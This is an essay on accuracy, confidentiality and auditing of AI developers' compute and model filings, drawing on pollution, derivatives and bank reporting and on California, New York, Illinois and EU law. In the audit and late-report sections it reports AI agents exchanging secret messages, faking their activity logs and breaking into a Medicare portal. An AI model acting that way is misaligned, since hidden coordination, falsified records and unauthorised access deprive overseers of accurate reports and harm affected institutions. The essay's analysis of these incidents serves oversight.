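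De Marchi and Hamilton (2006), in *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data*, tested those figures in two ways. They first compared the air emissions that plants reported with concentrations of the same chemicals at EPA monitors. When plants reported large drops, the monitors did not always show similar ones. Monitors also pick up pollution from other sources, so a mismatch at one site does not prove that a particular plant misreported.

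Their second test used Benford's law, a pattern in the first digits of many naturally occurring sets of numbers. The expected share of numbers that start with the digit d is:

log10(1 + 1/d)

This gives about 30% for 1 and less than 5% for 9. People who make up numbers tend to spread the first digits more evenly. De Marchi and Hamilton expected the companies' filings to follow the law where low first digits were also the most common in the monitor readings. The filings for lead and nitric acid, two heavily regulated chemicals, did not. The researchers concluded that plants were not reporting accurate estimates for these chemicals, though the test can't distinguish deliberate lies from crude guesses.

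Some errors came from misunderstanding the rules. In 1997 NACWA, an association of sewage agencies, compared factories' filings with treatment plants' own monitoring. Factories had reported releases of acids that they had used to neutralise waste water, when they should have entered zero. There were still problems in 2019, when the EPA's inspector general warned that the published figures for chemicals released from public sewage works were inaccurate, according to infoDOCKET's *EPA's Inspector General Issues Management Alert* (2019).

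Public access does not guarantee that someone will notice an error. A ProPublica reporter investigated an apparent hot spot of cancer-causing air in Portland and found that it was not real. The data had already been public on the EPA's website. If an AI company published a wrong chip count, it could likewise go uncorrected unless someone had a reason to check it and other evidence to compare it with.

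### Derivatives data that regulators couldn't use

After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress required dealers to report their swaps to central databases. A swap is a contract in which two parties exchange payments that depend on something like an interest rate. The first reports were due around the start of 2013, and within three months a member of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) admitted that the data were unusable.

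O'Malia (2013), in *CFTC's Implementation of Dodd-Frank*, said that the CFTC had told dealers what to report but not which format to use, so more than 70 dealers were sending data in more than 70 formats. The rules required over 1,000 fields for each swap, many of which arrived empty, and the agency's programs crashed when loading the files. Staff could not find the "London Whale" in the data, a JPMorgan trader whose enormous positions had lost the bank more than $6 billion the year before.

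Progress was slow. The CFTC announced a team from across its divisions to work on the problem only in January 2014, according to *Keynote Address by Commissioner Scott D. O'Malia* (2014). DeFrancesco reported in *Beware the Commodity Swap Data Swamp* that commodity swap data had got worse in the four years since reporting began.

BIS's proposed rule on computing clusters had a similar gap because it did not specify the number format for a chip's peak speed. One added sentence would have fixed this before the first filing, but afterwards BIS would have had to ask every company to recalculate.

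### How regulators reduced the errors

The European Union has better evidence on what works. Both parties to a derivatives contract report it to a database called a trade repository, and each party has a Legal Entity Identifier, a 20-character code that is the same in every country. Software can therefore pair the two reports and compare them. *Data quality dashboard for EMIR REFIT* (2025), from the EU's securities regulator, ESMA, lists the automatic tests, including one for trades that only one side has reported.

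In 2024 the EU introduced a single file format and standard product codes. The change was disruptive at first. The repositories rejected about 20% of reports when it took effect, but only 1% to 2.5% by February 2025, according to ESMA's *2024 Report on quality and use of data* (2025). ESMA's *2025 Report on quality and use of data* (2026) shows how errors in the accepted reports changed:

| Problem | Share of records, mid-2024 | Share of records, late 2025 |
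|---|---|---|
| The two sides report different numbers of trades | About 30% | 10% to 12% |
| The two sides report different numbers of positions | About 55% | 10% to 12% |
| Valuation out of date | 25% | Under 5% |
| End date blank or abnormal | 11% | 2% |

Missing valuations were more stubborn. They rose above 25% in the second quarter of 2025 before falling to about 10%.

Regulators also contacted the companies responsible for the worst errors. ESMA asked authorities in 18 countries to approach 86 companies about 228 problems. A year later, the number of misreported derivatives had fallen by at least half for 149 of them (65%). ESMA credits this mostly to the follow-up, but without a comparison group it is hard to separate that effect from companies getting used to the new format. Fines probably mattered less, since they totalled only €90,000 across the EU in 2024.

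Identifiers also need updating. DerivSource reports that the repositories differed in how they updated companies' codes after mergers. If two AI developers merged and one regulator kept both codes while another kept one, the regulators' lists would show different numbers of companies.

The US agencies try to catch errors at different stages. The EIA's online form checks entries before the operator submits them, fills in details that rarely change and offers lists of standard answers. The EPA phones plants after they submit their reports. EPA's *TRI Data Quality* explains that agency staff concentrate on the largest releases and the largest changes from the year before. The EPA also looks for plants that repeat quantities for more than two years or give different figures to its other programmes.

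Clear definitions prevent some errors that software can't catch. In a study of electricity companies in 2024 and 2025, the EIA found that they used several names for the same kind of supplier, including "third-party supplier" and "retail electric provider". AI companies could likewise interpret "cluster" or "internal model" differently.

### A quarterly form for AI compute

A form for AI could borrow most of its parts from these systems:

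| Field | What an AI company would enter | Closest model |
|---|---|---|
| Company | Its Legal Entity Identifier and its parent's | EU derivatives reports |
| Site and cluster | Location, and codes that the agency issues and never reuses | Form EIA-860 |
| Role | Owner, operator or tenant | Form EIA-860 |
| Hardware | The number of chips of each type | Generator lists in Form EIA-860 |
| Date | Holdings on the last day of the quarter, due 30 days later | Call Reports |
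| Model | A code issued when training starts | None |

The threshold should apply to everything a company and its affiliates own or rent, as Form PF's threshold does for fund assets. A threshold of 10,000 H100-equivalents, for example, would include a company with 600,000 chips spread over ten sites, which BIS's cluster threshold would have excluded.

Companies should report numbers of chips and let the agency convert them into H100-equivalents. Suppose Alder has 100,000 H100s and 100,000 of Google's TPUv7 chips, which have 2.3 times the H100's peak speed:

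100,000 + (100,000 × 2.3) = 330,000 H100-equivalents

If the agency later decided that a TPUv7 was worth three H100s for running models, Alder's total would become 400,000. The agency could recalculate every earlier quarter in the same way. If Alder had reported only the total of 330,000, nobody could tell whether a later change in the total came from its hardware or from the method.

The role and cluster fields would let the agency compare owners' and renters' reports on the same machines. Suppose Fir, an invented cloud company, reports that it owns 150,000 H100s in cluster F-07 and rents 120,000 of them to Alder. Alder reports that it rents 90,000 chips in F-07. Software would flag the 30,000-chip gap, and the agency could ask both companies about it. Perhaps Fir counted chips it had not yet delivered. The shared cluster code would also prevent the double counting that affects company accounts.

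A company can change its behaviour just before a fixed reporting date. Banks sometimes shrink their balance sheets at the end of a quarter, so Call Reports also include quarterly averages. An AI company can't easily sell a data centre for a day, but it can switch chips from internal research to serving customers within minutes. The form should therefore record who owns the chips on the last day of the quarter and how companies used them on average over the quarter.

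Model codes would be the hardest part because a developer may use one name for a model during training and another when it goes on sale, then update it several times. With a lasting code, officials could link an EU documentation form, a California incident report and an entry in a federal agency's inventory to the same model. A code could also reveal that an unreleased model exists without describing it.

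The agency would have to decide when an updated model becomes a new one. It could give each significant version its own code and record the earlier version it came from, so that readers could group the versions as they liked. The agency would still have to define "significant", for example as a set amount of additional training compute.

A method from pollution research could help check the chip counts. The National Academies describe estimating a factory's unmeasured releases of a chemical by subtracting the amount that leaves in products from the amount that comes in. This can be very imprecise. If a factory buys 1,000,000 pounds and ships 990,000 in its products, the estimated release is 10,000 pounds, and a 1% error in the shipment figure could almost double that estimate or reduce it to nearly zero.

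The same subtraction works much better for chips because companies keep most of what they buy. If Alder bought 500,000 chips and sold or scrapped 50,000, it should have 450,000 left. A 1% error in the purchase figure would change the result by only 5,000 chips.

### How AI differs from these industries

BIS expected no more than 15 companies to exceed its thresholds, so an agency could phone every one of them each quarter. But with so few filers, statistical tests would be far less useful. If 15 companies each filed one total every quarter, the agency would have 60 numbers a year. Under Benford's law about 18 should start with 1, but accurate figures could easily produce anything from 11 to 25. It would also be much harder to publish totals without exposing a single company's figures.

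A missing filer would also distort AI compute data more than pollution data. When Minnesota officials searched for plants that had failed to report toxic releases, they found many, but most were small polluters and the totals hardly changed. If Google, which has an estimated quarter of the world's AI compute, were missing from a worldwide count, every other owner's share would look a third larger than it was.

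AI hardware also changes much faster than power plants. In October 2024 the EIA published its survey of the generators that existed at the end of 2023, a nine-month delay that matters little for machines that run for decades. At Emberson's estimated growth rate for AI chips, the world's stock would have grown by a factor of about 2.4 in that time. An AI form would need the Call Reports' 30-day deadline and quick publication. A postponement as long as Form PF's, more than two years so far, would make the first figures far less useful for judging how the industry had changed.

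The biggest difference between these systems and AI reporting is that megawatts, pounds and dollars have settled meanings, while AI capability has no standard unit. Two developers with the same number of chips can produce models of very different quality. The EPA faces a milder version of this problem because chemicals differ in toxicity, so it collects data in pounds and calculates risk scores separately. An AI agency could similarly collect chip counts and publish them alongside models' test results.

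However, a chemical's toxicity doesn't change from year to year, whereas AI tests become less useful as models learn to solve them. The agency could use a new test to compare Alder's and Birch's models in the same quarter. To measure how far either company had advanced since the old test, it would also have to run that company's earlier models on the new one, and the company may no longer have those models available.

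## Keeping filings confidential while publishing totals

Most of the laws that govern AI filings make them confidential, so an agency could collect excellent quarterly data on AI compute and still be unable to publish it. The usual compromise is to publish totals, as the SEC does with Form PF. This works well when thousands of companies file, but much less well when two or three companies hold most of what the agency is counting.

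### Who may read a filing

| Law | What it keeps from the public | Who else in government may receive it |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Incident reports, internal-use summaries and whistleblowers' reports | The Legislature, the Governor, the federal government and state agencies, though the law names nobody for internal-use summaries |
| New York's RAISE Act | Incident reports and internal-use summaries | Any government body the office chooses |
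| Defense Production Act | All answers to BIS surveys | The law names nobody |
| Freedom of Information Act | Business information that companies keep private | Not covered, because the law deals with public requests |
| EU AI Act | Trade secrets, other confidential business information and security information | The Commission and national authorities that apply the Act |

The two state laws exempt whole documents from public-records requests. Officials don't have to decide whether releasing a particular sentence would harm anyone, so even a summary stating that a developer found no risk stays secret.

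California and New York differ more in how they share filings. California officials must "strongly consider" risks to trade secrets, public safety, cybersecurity and national security before they pass on an incident report, according to CounselStack's copy of SB 53. Legislators may receive a version with trade secrets removed, according to CalMatters (2025). Under New York's RAISE Act, as published by the State Senate, the office "may consider" those risks but does not have to. Reports remain exempt from New York's public-records law after the office shares them.

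*New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes that states exchange confidential reports through a platform that financial regulators already use. New York's law seems to allow this because it lets the office send reports to "other governmental entities". California's law refers to "appropriate state agencies", which might mean only California's own agencies. Sharing would help officials compare developers' filings, but it would not give the public any more information.

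The Bureau of Industry and Security treats every answer to its Defense Production Act surveys as confidential, whether or not the company asks it to. Only the Bureau's Under Secretary can apply the Act's national-defence exception, and the public's interest in knowing who owns the country's compute would not be enough to justify it. Under the U.S. Code's *Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel*, an official who wilfully discloses an answer faces a fine of up to $10,000, a year in prison, or both. The Act makes no exception for Congress, whereas export-control law lets some committees request licence data.

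### What federal law counts as confidential

If a new federal law required AI filings but had no confidentiality provision, the Freedom of Information Act would determine what the public could see. Its fourth exemption covers trade secrets and confidential commercial or financial information. For decades, courts usually asked whether releasing the information would cause substantial competitive harm.

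The Supreme Court dropped that test in 2019, after a newspaper, the Argus Leader, requested data on food-stamp payments to individual grocery shops. According to the Department of Justice's summary, *Food Mktg. Inst. v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), commercial information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government has promised to do the same. The court did not decide whether the promise is necessary.

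Justice Breyer, joined by two colleagues, would have required "genuine harm" to the owner's business, not just embarrassment. He argued that the law exists partly to reveal dealings between government and business, so they should not be able to block disclosure just by agreeing to keep something private. Justice Gorsuch answered for the majority that Congress wanted a balance between disclosure and privacy, and that companies may cooperate more readily if officials can promise them privacy. This argument is strongest for voluntary programmes, because a company would have to file a mandatory compute report even without such a promise, although it might answer less fully.

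The ruling makes it easier to withhold information about AI. For example, the government withheld the names of AI companies' trusted partners in October 2026. Under the old test, it would probably have had to argue that releasing the names would harm those companies competitively. Requesters can still argue that disclosure would do no harm, because a 2016 amendment allows agencies to withhold information only if they foresee harm to an interest that an exemption protects. However, courts disagree about whether the loss of privacy is enough harm.

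The information must also be commercial. In July 2025 a federal appeals court ordered the Labor Department to release reports on the race and ethnicity of federal contractors' employees because the data were not commercial, according to National Law Review's *Ninth Circuit Affirms Disclosure of EEO-1 Reports Under FOIA* (2025). A chip count is almost certainly commercial. The number of employees who can use an internal model is less clearly so, because it describes a workforce but also reveals something about how a company does research.

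### Trade secrets, security and embarrassment

Suppose a fictional developer, Alder, tells an agency what it pays for each chip, which building holds its best model's weights, and that only 40 directors can use that model. A competitor could use the price in its own negotiations, so Alder can reasonably call it a trade secret. A thief could use the location, so there is a security reason to hide it. The restriction to 40 directors might give competitors a small clue about Alder's plans, but Alder would probably want to hide it mainly because it looks bad.

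All the laws in the table can protect the price, and most can protect the location. They differ on the 40 directors:

- The Defense Production Act would protect the figure because it protects every answer.
- California and New York would protect it if it appeared in an internal-use summary, because they exempt the whole document.
- The Freedom of Information Act would probably protect it if a court considered it commercial and Alder had kept it private.
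- The EU's position is less clear.

Article 78 of the EU AI Act protects trade secrets, which under EU law must have commercial value because they are secret, so information that is merely embarrassing does not qualify. But the article also protects "confidential business information", a looser term. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) warns that companies may claim that even a system's basic functions are proprietary. The article makes an exception for cases covered by the EU's trade secrets directive, such as exposing wrongdoing in the public interest.

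*Authority-Mediated Trade Secrecy in the AI Act* (Margoni and King, 2026) describes a system in which more sensitive information goes to smaller audiences. This makes sense for prices and locations. It is much harder to justify for facts about who controls a model, because the public has the strongest interest in those facts and competitors can do little with them.

The RAISE Act's exemption doesn't cover New York's ownership statements, so they should fall under the state's ordinary public-records law. That law still requires substantial competitive injury before an agency can withhold business information that isn't a trade secret. A developer would have to explain how a competitor could hurt it by learning who its investors are.

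### How a total can reveal one company's figure

If only two companies file, each can subtract its own figure from the published total and learn the other's. Statistical agencies therefore usually require at least three filers. But a minimum number does not protect a company much larger than the rest, because the total will be close to that company's figure.

The second-largest company can make the best estimate, because it can subtract the most. sdcTools' *Magnitude tabular data*, a handbook for statistical agencies, recommends the p-percent rule to prevent this. The agency withholds a total if:

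total − largest − second largest < p% of the largest

The left side is what all the other companies hold. It is also the amount by which the second-largest company would overestimate the largest. The rule requires that error to be at least p% of the true figure. These invented industries each have five companies, and p is 15:

| | Concentrated industry | Less concentrated industry |
|---|---|---|
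| Companies' shares (%) | 70, 22, 4, 2, 2 | 40, 25, 20, 10, 5 |
| Left without the two largest | 8 | 35 |
| 15% of the largest | 10.5 | 6 |
| Second company's estimate of the largest | 100 − 22 = 78 | 100 − 25 = 75 |
| Error in that estimate | 11% | 88% |
| Result | Withhold the total | Publish the total |

If the concentrated industry had 1 million H100-equivalents, the company with 220,000 could subtract its own from the total and work out that the largest company had at most 780,000. The true figure is 700,000. In the less concentrated industry, the same method would give an upper limit of 750,000 for a company that had 400,000.

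The handbook shows that a simpler rule, which withholds a total only when one company has more than 90% of it, can fail to protect a company's figure. If two companies have 50,000 and 49,000 out of 100,000, neither is close to 90%, but the smaller can subtract its own figure from the total and estimate the larger's to within 2%.

### Why the figures disappear as power concentrates

The only difference between the two industries is how unequal their companies are. If the less concentrated industry gradually became as concentrated as the other, the agency would publish a total every quarter until the two largest companies were large enough relative to the rest, and then stop. Outsiders would therefore lose the total when they had the most reason to want it.

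With p at 15, the rule never hides a total when the two largest companies together account for less than about 87% of it, and always does when they account for more than about 93%. Between those points, the result depends on how the two companies' combined share is split. In the example, they account for 92%, and the agency withholds the total because one is so much larger than the other.

World ownership of AI compute is far less concentrated than this. Epoch AI estimates that Google has about a quarter. Even if another company had the same share, the rest would still have 50%, far above the 3.75% that the rule would require. A government with complete data could therefore publish a world total today. Narrower totals would be more difficult to publish, because a total for one country, one type of chip or one use, such as running internal models, could easily have only one or two large contributors.

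The handbook considers it essential to keep p secret. In the less concentrated industry, the second-largest company can work out that the largest company's figure is at most 75. If it knew that p was 15, it could divide 75 by 1.15 and lower that limit to about 65, because the agency would have withheld the total if the largest figure were any higher. Keeping p secret prevents this, but it also makes it harder for the public to tell why a total is missing, so a missing total is less useful as a warning than it might seem.

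### How a second table can undo the protection

Suppose the concentrated industry consists of five cloud companies, and the agency withholds their total. In the same table, it reports that AI developers own 180,000 H100-equivalents. A second table divides all owners' chips by region, with 650,000 in the west and 530,000 in the east. Anyone can recover the missing total:

650,000 + 530,000 − 180,000 = 1,000,000

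The company with 220,000 can now make the estimate that the agency was trying to prevent. The total for all owners is safe to publish by itself, and the developers' total could be too, but subtracting one from the other gives the total for the remaining owners, which is not safe to publish.

To stop this, the agency has to withhold a second figure that would otherwise be safe to publish, such as the developers' total. Statisticians call this secondary suppression. Readers lose good data as a result, and they can't assume that every missing figure was withheld to hide a dominant company.

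Figures from outside the agency can cause the same problem. If four of five companies told their investors how many chips they owned, anyone could subtract those numbers from the published total and find the fifth company's count. AI companies also publish their power capacity and spending, so an agency would have to check its tables against a growing amount of public information.

### Six ways to publish more

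The easiest remedy is to publish ranges instead of exact figures. If the agency reported that the cloud companies had between 750,000 and 1.25 million H100-equivalents, the second-largest company could only place the largest between 530,000 and 1.03 million. But ranges can hide big changes, since a company listed as having "25% to 50%" of the total could go from 26% to 49% and stay in the same range.

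Delaying publication works unusually well for AI hardware because the number of chips grows so quickly that a competitor learns little about a company's current capacity from a year-old count. Each company's share of the total may still be informative, since shares don't necessarily change as fast as the total. But a year is a long time to wait if one developer is pulling ahead, so delayed figures suit historical research better than early warning.

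An agency could also publish an index of concentration. The most common is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of the companies' percentage shares:

Concentrated: 70² + 22² + 4² + 2² + 2² = 5,408

Less concentrated: 40² + 25² + 20² + 10² + 5² = 2,750

The 2023 US merger guidelines treat a market with an index above 1,800 as highly concentrated, so both industries qualify. The index shows the trend without revealing how many chips exist, but readers can still use it to estimate the largest company's share. The square root of 5,408 is about 73.5, so that share is no more than 73.5%. A company with a 22% share could subtract 22² from the index first and lower the limit to 70.2%, almost exactly the true figure. The index also leaves out names, so it would not change if the two largest companies swapped places.

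Companies can consent to publication. In the concentrated industry, the agency would need permission only from the largest company, because the total reveals only that company's figure too closely. But that company has the most reason to refuse if it is worried about competition regulators. The government could make consent a condition of large contracts, but that would miss companies that don't want the contracts.

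Secure access lets approved researchers study the original filings. The US Census Bureau offers this access to confidential company records, and its staff check results before researchers can remove them. Researchers could test whether the agency's totals were right and whether its ranges concealed a trend. With only about 15 companies in the data, many findings would identify a company, so researchers might be unable to publish them. Access to filings under the Defense Production Act would probably also require a change in the law.

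The most useful remedy is to legally require the agency to publish, by name, any company's figure above a set threshold. Suppose the threshold were 100,000 H100-equivalents. The agency would publish 700,000 for the largest company and 220,000 for the second, and combine the other three into a total of 80,000. That total passes the p-percent rule, because removing the two largest of the three leaves 20,000, which is more than 15% of the largest one's 40,000. Outsiders could use the published figures to track concentration, while the smaller companies' individual figures would stay confidential.

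Such a duty would also avoid most of the dispute over confidentiality, because a company could hardly claim that a figure was confidential if the law required it to publish that figure every quarter. Competitors would learn more about the largest owners' capacity, but banks already accept a similar drawback with their Call Reports. The duty could leave out prices, exact locations and planned purchases, which companies have much better reasons to keep secret.

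### What California and New York will publish

From 1 January 2027, Cal OES must produce an anonymised yearly report on incidents, which can include those reported by the public. The report must leave out anything that would compromise a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The state's Attorney General must also start publishing yearly summaries of whistleblowers' reports by the same date, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*.

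Neither report is likely to show concentration. Ten incidents at one developer and one incident at each of ten developers could produce the same total. Even a breakdown by developer would be a poor measure of power, because a careless small company might have more incidents than a careful large one. Anonymity may also be difficult to maintain. If California recorded only one incident in a year and newspapers had covered it, readers could probably identify the developer even if the report left out its name. Cal OES might respond by publishing even less detail.

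New York's yearly report, due from 2028, could be more informative because the office can add recommended changes to the law and anything it considers relevant to frontier model safety. The report goes to the governor, legislative leaders and senior members of two technology committees.

The public should get some information from New York much sooner. The new office has opened registration for large developers ahead of the 1 January deadline, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). If its published list of filers shrank from eight names to five over several years, that could indicate consolidation, although a developer might also leave the list because its revenue fell or it stopped working in New York.

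A better measure would be how many privately held developers have an owner in common, which the office could count because it will already know who owns at least 5% of each. This would show whether an investor has stakes in several competing developers, without naming anyone. The office would have to decide that shared ownership is relevant to safety, which seems reasonable, since one investor could press several developers to release models faster. If it also wanted to publish the owners' names, it could use its power to consider additional publication requirements.

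## Checking whether developers' reports are accurate

California and New York will soon publish summaries of what developers tell them, but those summaries can't be more accurate than the filings. A filing can go wrong in four ways: it can omit something, be vague, give a false figure or arrive late. Suppose Alder, the invented developer, has 600,000 chips, three unreleased models and 40 directors who can use the strongest model. It could leave out a model, describe access as "limited", report 400,000 chips or file two months late. The table lists the available checks from weakest to strongest.

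| Check | Omission | Vague wording | False figure | Late filing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalties | Only if someone else finds it | Rarely | Only if someone else finds it | Yes, if the deadline is clear |
| Employee reports | Yes | Sometimes | Yes | Yes |
| Outside audits | Only within the audit's scope | Yes | Only if the auditor tests the figure | Yes |
| Demands for documents | If officials know what to ask for | Yes | Yes | Yes |
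| Independent records | Yes for chips, rarely for models | No | Yes for chips | No |

### Penalties and the good-faith exception

California's SB 53 and Illinois's SB 315 ban materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about a large developer's compliance with its own safety framework. SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, makes an exception for statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances, so a sincere but careless false claim would still break the law. Without some exception, lawyers would probably tell developers to write as little as possible, and the filings would become vaguer.

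A false chip count probably falls outside this ban, because it concerns neither subject. Illinois also requires an ownership statement like New York's, renewed every year. A developer faces a separate penalty of $1,000 for each day it fails to correct false information in that statement, so hiding an owner for a year could cost it $365,000.

The maximum penalty in California is $1 million per violation, according to the law firm O'Melveny. Illinois can charge up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, so the first fine would be:

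$1 million ÷ $17 billion = about 0.006%

Anthropic took in that much roughly every eight minutes. The EU can fine a developer up to 3% of its annual worldwide turnover, including for giving incorrect or misleading answers to a request for information. At Anthropic's third-quarter rate, annual revenue would be $68 billion and the maximum fine about $2 billion.

Suppose a developer could gain $50 million by hiding a new model from its competitors. A $1 million fine would not outweigh that gain even if regulators were certain to discover the model. A $2 billion fine would outweigh it if the chance of discovery were above 2.5%, though regulators might impose much less than the maximum.

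Defenders of small fines can argue that reputation and contracts matter more, and this is probably right about large lies that become public. A company that lies to a regulator may lose customers and government work, and if its shares trade publicly, investors can sue. But the internal-use summaries are confidential, so customers may never hear that one was false. A company that fears for its reputation also has a reason to hide bad news.

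### What employees can report

Employees are the most likely to notice an omission, because they know which models they use. SB 53's whistleblower protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. San Francisco Public Press' *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025) found that early drafts covered every employee, contractor and board member, but amendments in early September 2025 narrowed the wording. Federal laws on aviation, cars and railways protect any employee or contractor.

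Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, which co-sponsored the bill, defended the change, arguing that some people might use wider protection unfairly against companies and that developers had legitimate worries about trade secrets. Those worries are a good reason not to protect leaks to competitors or the press, but a weaker reason to exclude people who report to officials, since Illinois, for example, exempts employees' reports from its public-records law.

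A protected employee can report a false filing before any disaster occurs, because both states also protect reports about violations of the law itself. However, the employees most likely to notice a false chip count work in finance or data centres, and the AI laws don't protect them. They would have to rely on general whistleblower laws, which SB 315 leaves in place.

Employees can stay quiet for fear of losing money, even when the law protects them. William Saunders, a former OpenAI employee, told a Senate committee in 2024 that staff could lose all their equity unless they signed an agreement not to criticise the company. The San Francisco Public Press points out that SB 53 protects salaries and benefits but does not mention this kind of threat.

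### Illinois's yearly audit

SB 315 requires large frontier developers in Illinois to hire an independent auditor every year from 1 January 2028. The auditor must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Accountants have such standards for financial statements, but there is no settled equivalent for the safety of frontier models. SB 315 does not name anyone to write one or to license auditors.

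The auditor must also have experience of employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. An accounting firm could qualify by hiring specialists, which is useful because few organisations are good at both auditing and AI safety. However, the developer initially decides whether a candidate is competent.

SB 315 bars the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other, and the developer can't make payment depend on the audit's result. The developer still chooses the auditor, pays the bill and can hire someone else the following year. The law does not say whether a large consulting contract counts as a financial interest. The auditor's report must list any conflicts among the staff who worked on it, which could include owning Anthropic shares now that they trade publicly.

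The auditor can see everything reasonably necessary for the work, including the unredacted versions of published documents. To protect secrets, the developer can forbid notes or copies and require the auditor to read material on the developer's premises. Without copies, an auditor will find it hard to tell whether a figure has changed since the previous year.

The audit covers only the section of the act that contains the duties on frameworks, release reports and internal-use summaries. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, a summary from the law firm Skadden by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), describes it as an audit of compliance with the whole act, but the statute refers only to "this Section". Incident reports and ownership statements are in separate sections. An auditor could check whether Alder followed its framework's procedure for responding to incidents, but would have no duty to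 check whether Alder had reported every incident to the state.

Illinois will accept compliance with a federal incident-reporting rule in place of its own requirements only if the federal rule requires independent audits of both risk assessments and incident reporting.

Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and Attorney General. The statute gives officials access to the report "with redactions", so they may not have a right to read the redacted passages. Developers may redact only what is necessary to protect certain interests or comply with the law. The auditor checks whether they follow this rule, so an auditor who thought a redaction was unnecessary might be able to report it as a breach.

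### Why a clean audit could miss a model

A developer writes its own framework, so the audit mainly tests whether the company kept its promises. Suppose a developer called Alder promises in its framework to assess the risks of every model that its staff use extensively. Its staff use three models extensively, but Alder lists only two for the auditor. The auditor finds an assessment for each listed model and passes Alder without checking whether the third was assessed.

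Financial auditors call this a problem of completeness. They check that the items in a company's books are real, but they also look for items that should be in the books and aren't. For AI, the best place to look would be the records of what the company's chips were doing. If Alder ran 500,000 H100s for a 90-day quarter, it used 45 million H100-days. Suppose it can attribute 30 million to customers and 10 million to the two listed models:

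45 million − 30 million − 10 million = 5 million H100-days unexplained

At 40% utilisation, that is about 1.7 × 10^26 operations, enough to train another frontier model. An auditor who saw this gap could ask Alder to explain it. But SB 315 doesn't require auditors to make the comparison, and if the framework doesn't cover total compute, Alder could argue that the records are not reasonably necessary for the audit. A clean report therefore wouldn't confirm how many chips Alder has or how many models it uses. Lawmakers could require the auditor to certify both numbers.

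### Auditors that companies invite in

The six companies that signed the White House Accord are due to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026, a year before Illinois's requirement begins. Some companies have also invited outside researchers to investigate particular incidents. After its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI gave access to two research groups, METR and Redwood Research.

| | Illinois audit | Accord auditors | METR and Redwood's review |
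|---|---|---|---|
| Basis | State law | Voluntary pledge | OpenAI's invitation |
| Subject | Frameworks, release reports and internal-use summaries | Model safety | One series of events |
| Deadline | Every year | For hiring the auditor, but not for finishing the work | None in law |
| Publication | Redacted report within 30 days | Not among the dated commitments | Public report |

The METR and Redwood review shows what skilled outsiders can find. According to Mission Local, about 1,200 agents discovered a message board where agents were leaving each other secret messages, and some agents faked parts of their own activity logs. Faked logs could affect any kind of audit, because even an honest company could give an auditor false figures if its models had altered the records.

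However, OpenAI restricted the review to the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although it had detected irregular activity in May. The researchers also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the security failures extended or how effectively the company had investigated them. The review therefore provided good evidence about the agents but little about the company. If the Accord's signatories can set similar limits, their auditors could miss the same kinds of failure.

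### Demands for documents

A regulator with legal powers can question a company without its consent. The European Commission can now demand information about general-purpose models, and US regulators can sometimes use older laws to do the same. These demands work well when a report is vague, because officials can keep asking until they get a number, but less well when it omits something, since officials may not know that a model exists.

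Requests without legal force are much weaker. Mission Local reported that members of Congress asked OpenAI for important records about the Hugging Face attack and got little. Iowa Attorney General Brenna Bird led 15 states in demanding an explanation. Their *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026) argued that the company might have broken consumer-protection and data-privacy laws. It also cited press reports that monitoring systems had been disconnected in earlier tests and that OpenAI's staff sometimes struggled to keep up with the data from its evaluations. If those reports are right, even a company that wanted to answer fully might not know what its models had done. California's Attorney General has opened a separate investigation.

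The Federal Trade Commission confirmed in October 2026 that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. CBS News reported that the commission wanted documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. No AI reporting duty applied, but the commission polices unfair and deceptive business practices, which Merken and Scarcella explain could include hiding known security weaknesses or making inaccurate claims about safeguards. This authority lets the commission check what companies have told the public. It would be harder to use against a company that had never mentioned an internal model, unless the silence misled or harmed consumers.

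### Chip sales, power use and other companies' accounts

Comparison with independent records is the strongest check on a figure, because a false one would survive only if another organisation's records were wrong too. Suppose Alder reports 400,000 H100s, all at its own sites. The chips' seller has records of delivering 620,000, and the electricity suppliers measure a computing load of 780 megawatts. At 1.3 kilowatts per chip:

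780,000 kilowatts ÷ 1.3 = 600,000 chips

The seller's figure and the power estimate differ by only 20,000, which could be chips that Alder hasn't installed yet. Alder's figure is 200,000 below the power estimate, and that gap needs a better explanation. Power use alone gives only a rough estimate of the number of chips, but it would be hard for Alder to explain why both records are so far above its figure.

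The main obstacle to checking developers' reports is lack of access to data. Chip makers don't publish lists of deliveries, and there is no regular US survey of data centres' electricity use. Outsiders can compare the accounts of companies that trade with each other, but often only one company names the other. An agency with the power to collect sales and electricity records could check the reports much more effectively.

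These records also provide little information about models. Of two companies with the same chips and electricity bills, one could have a single unreleased model and the other ten. Employees and auditors are still better sources for checking how many models a company has, or how many people can use them.

### Late reports in Australia and Philadelphia

On 19 June 2026, Canberra time, an internal OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The agent had been researching medical spending and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. Drawing on documents released by the Australian government, Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August. The company emailed the agency responsible on 10 September.

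According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), OpenAI said it had wanted to finish investigating before giving a detailed account, but accepted that it should have shared its early findings sooner. Kobie (2026) reports the prime minister's complaint in *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*.

No law seems to have required OpenAI to tell Australia. Nobody was hurt, so the breach would not have met California's definition of a critical safety incident. The US rule on reporting cybersecurity incidents to investors applies to public companies. US data-breach laws cover certain personal information, and OpenAI said it had no evidence that the agent had accessed any. The EU's code of practice may have required a report, but to the AI Office in Brussels. Australia plans to introduce its own AI safety law in 2027.

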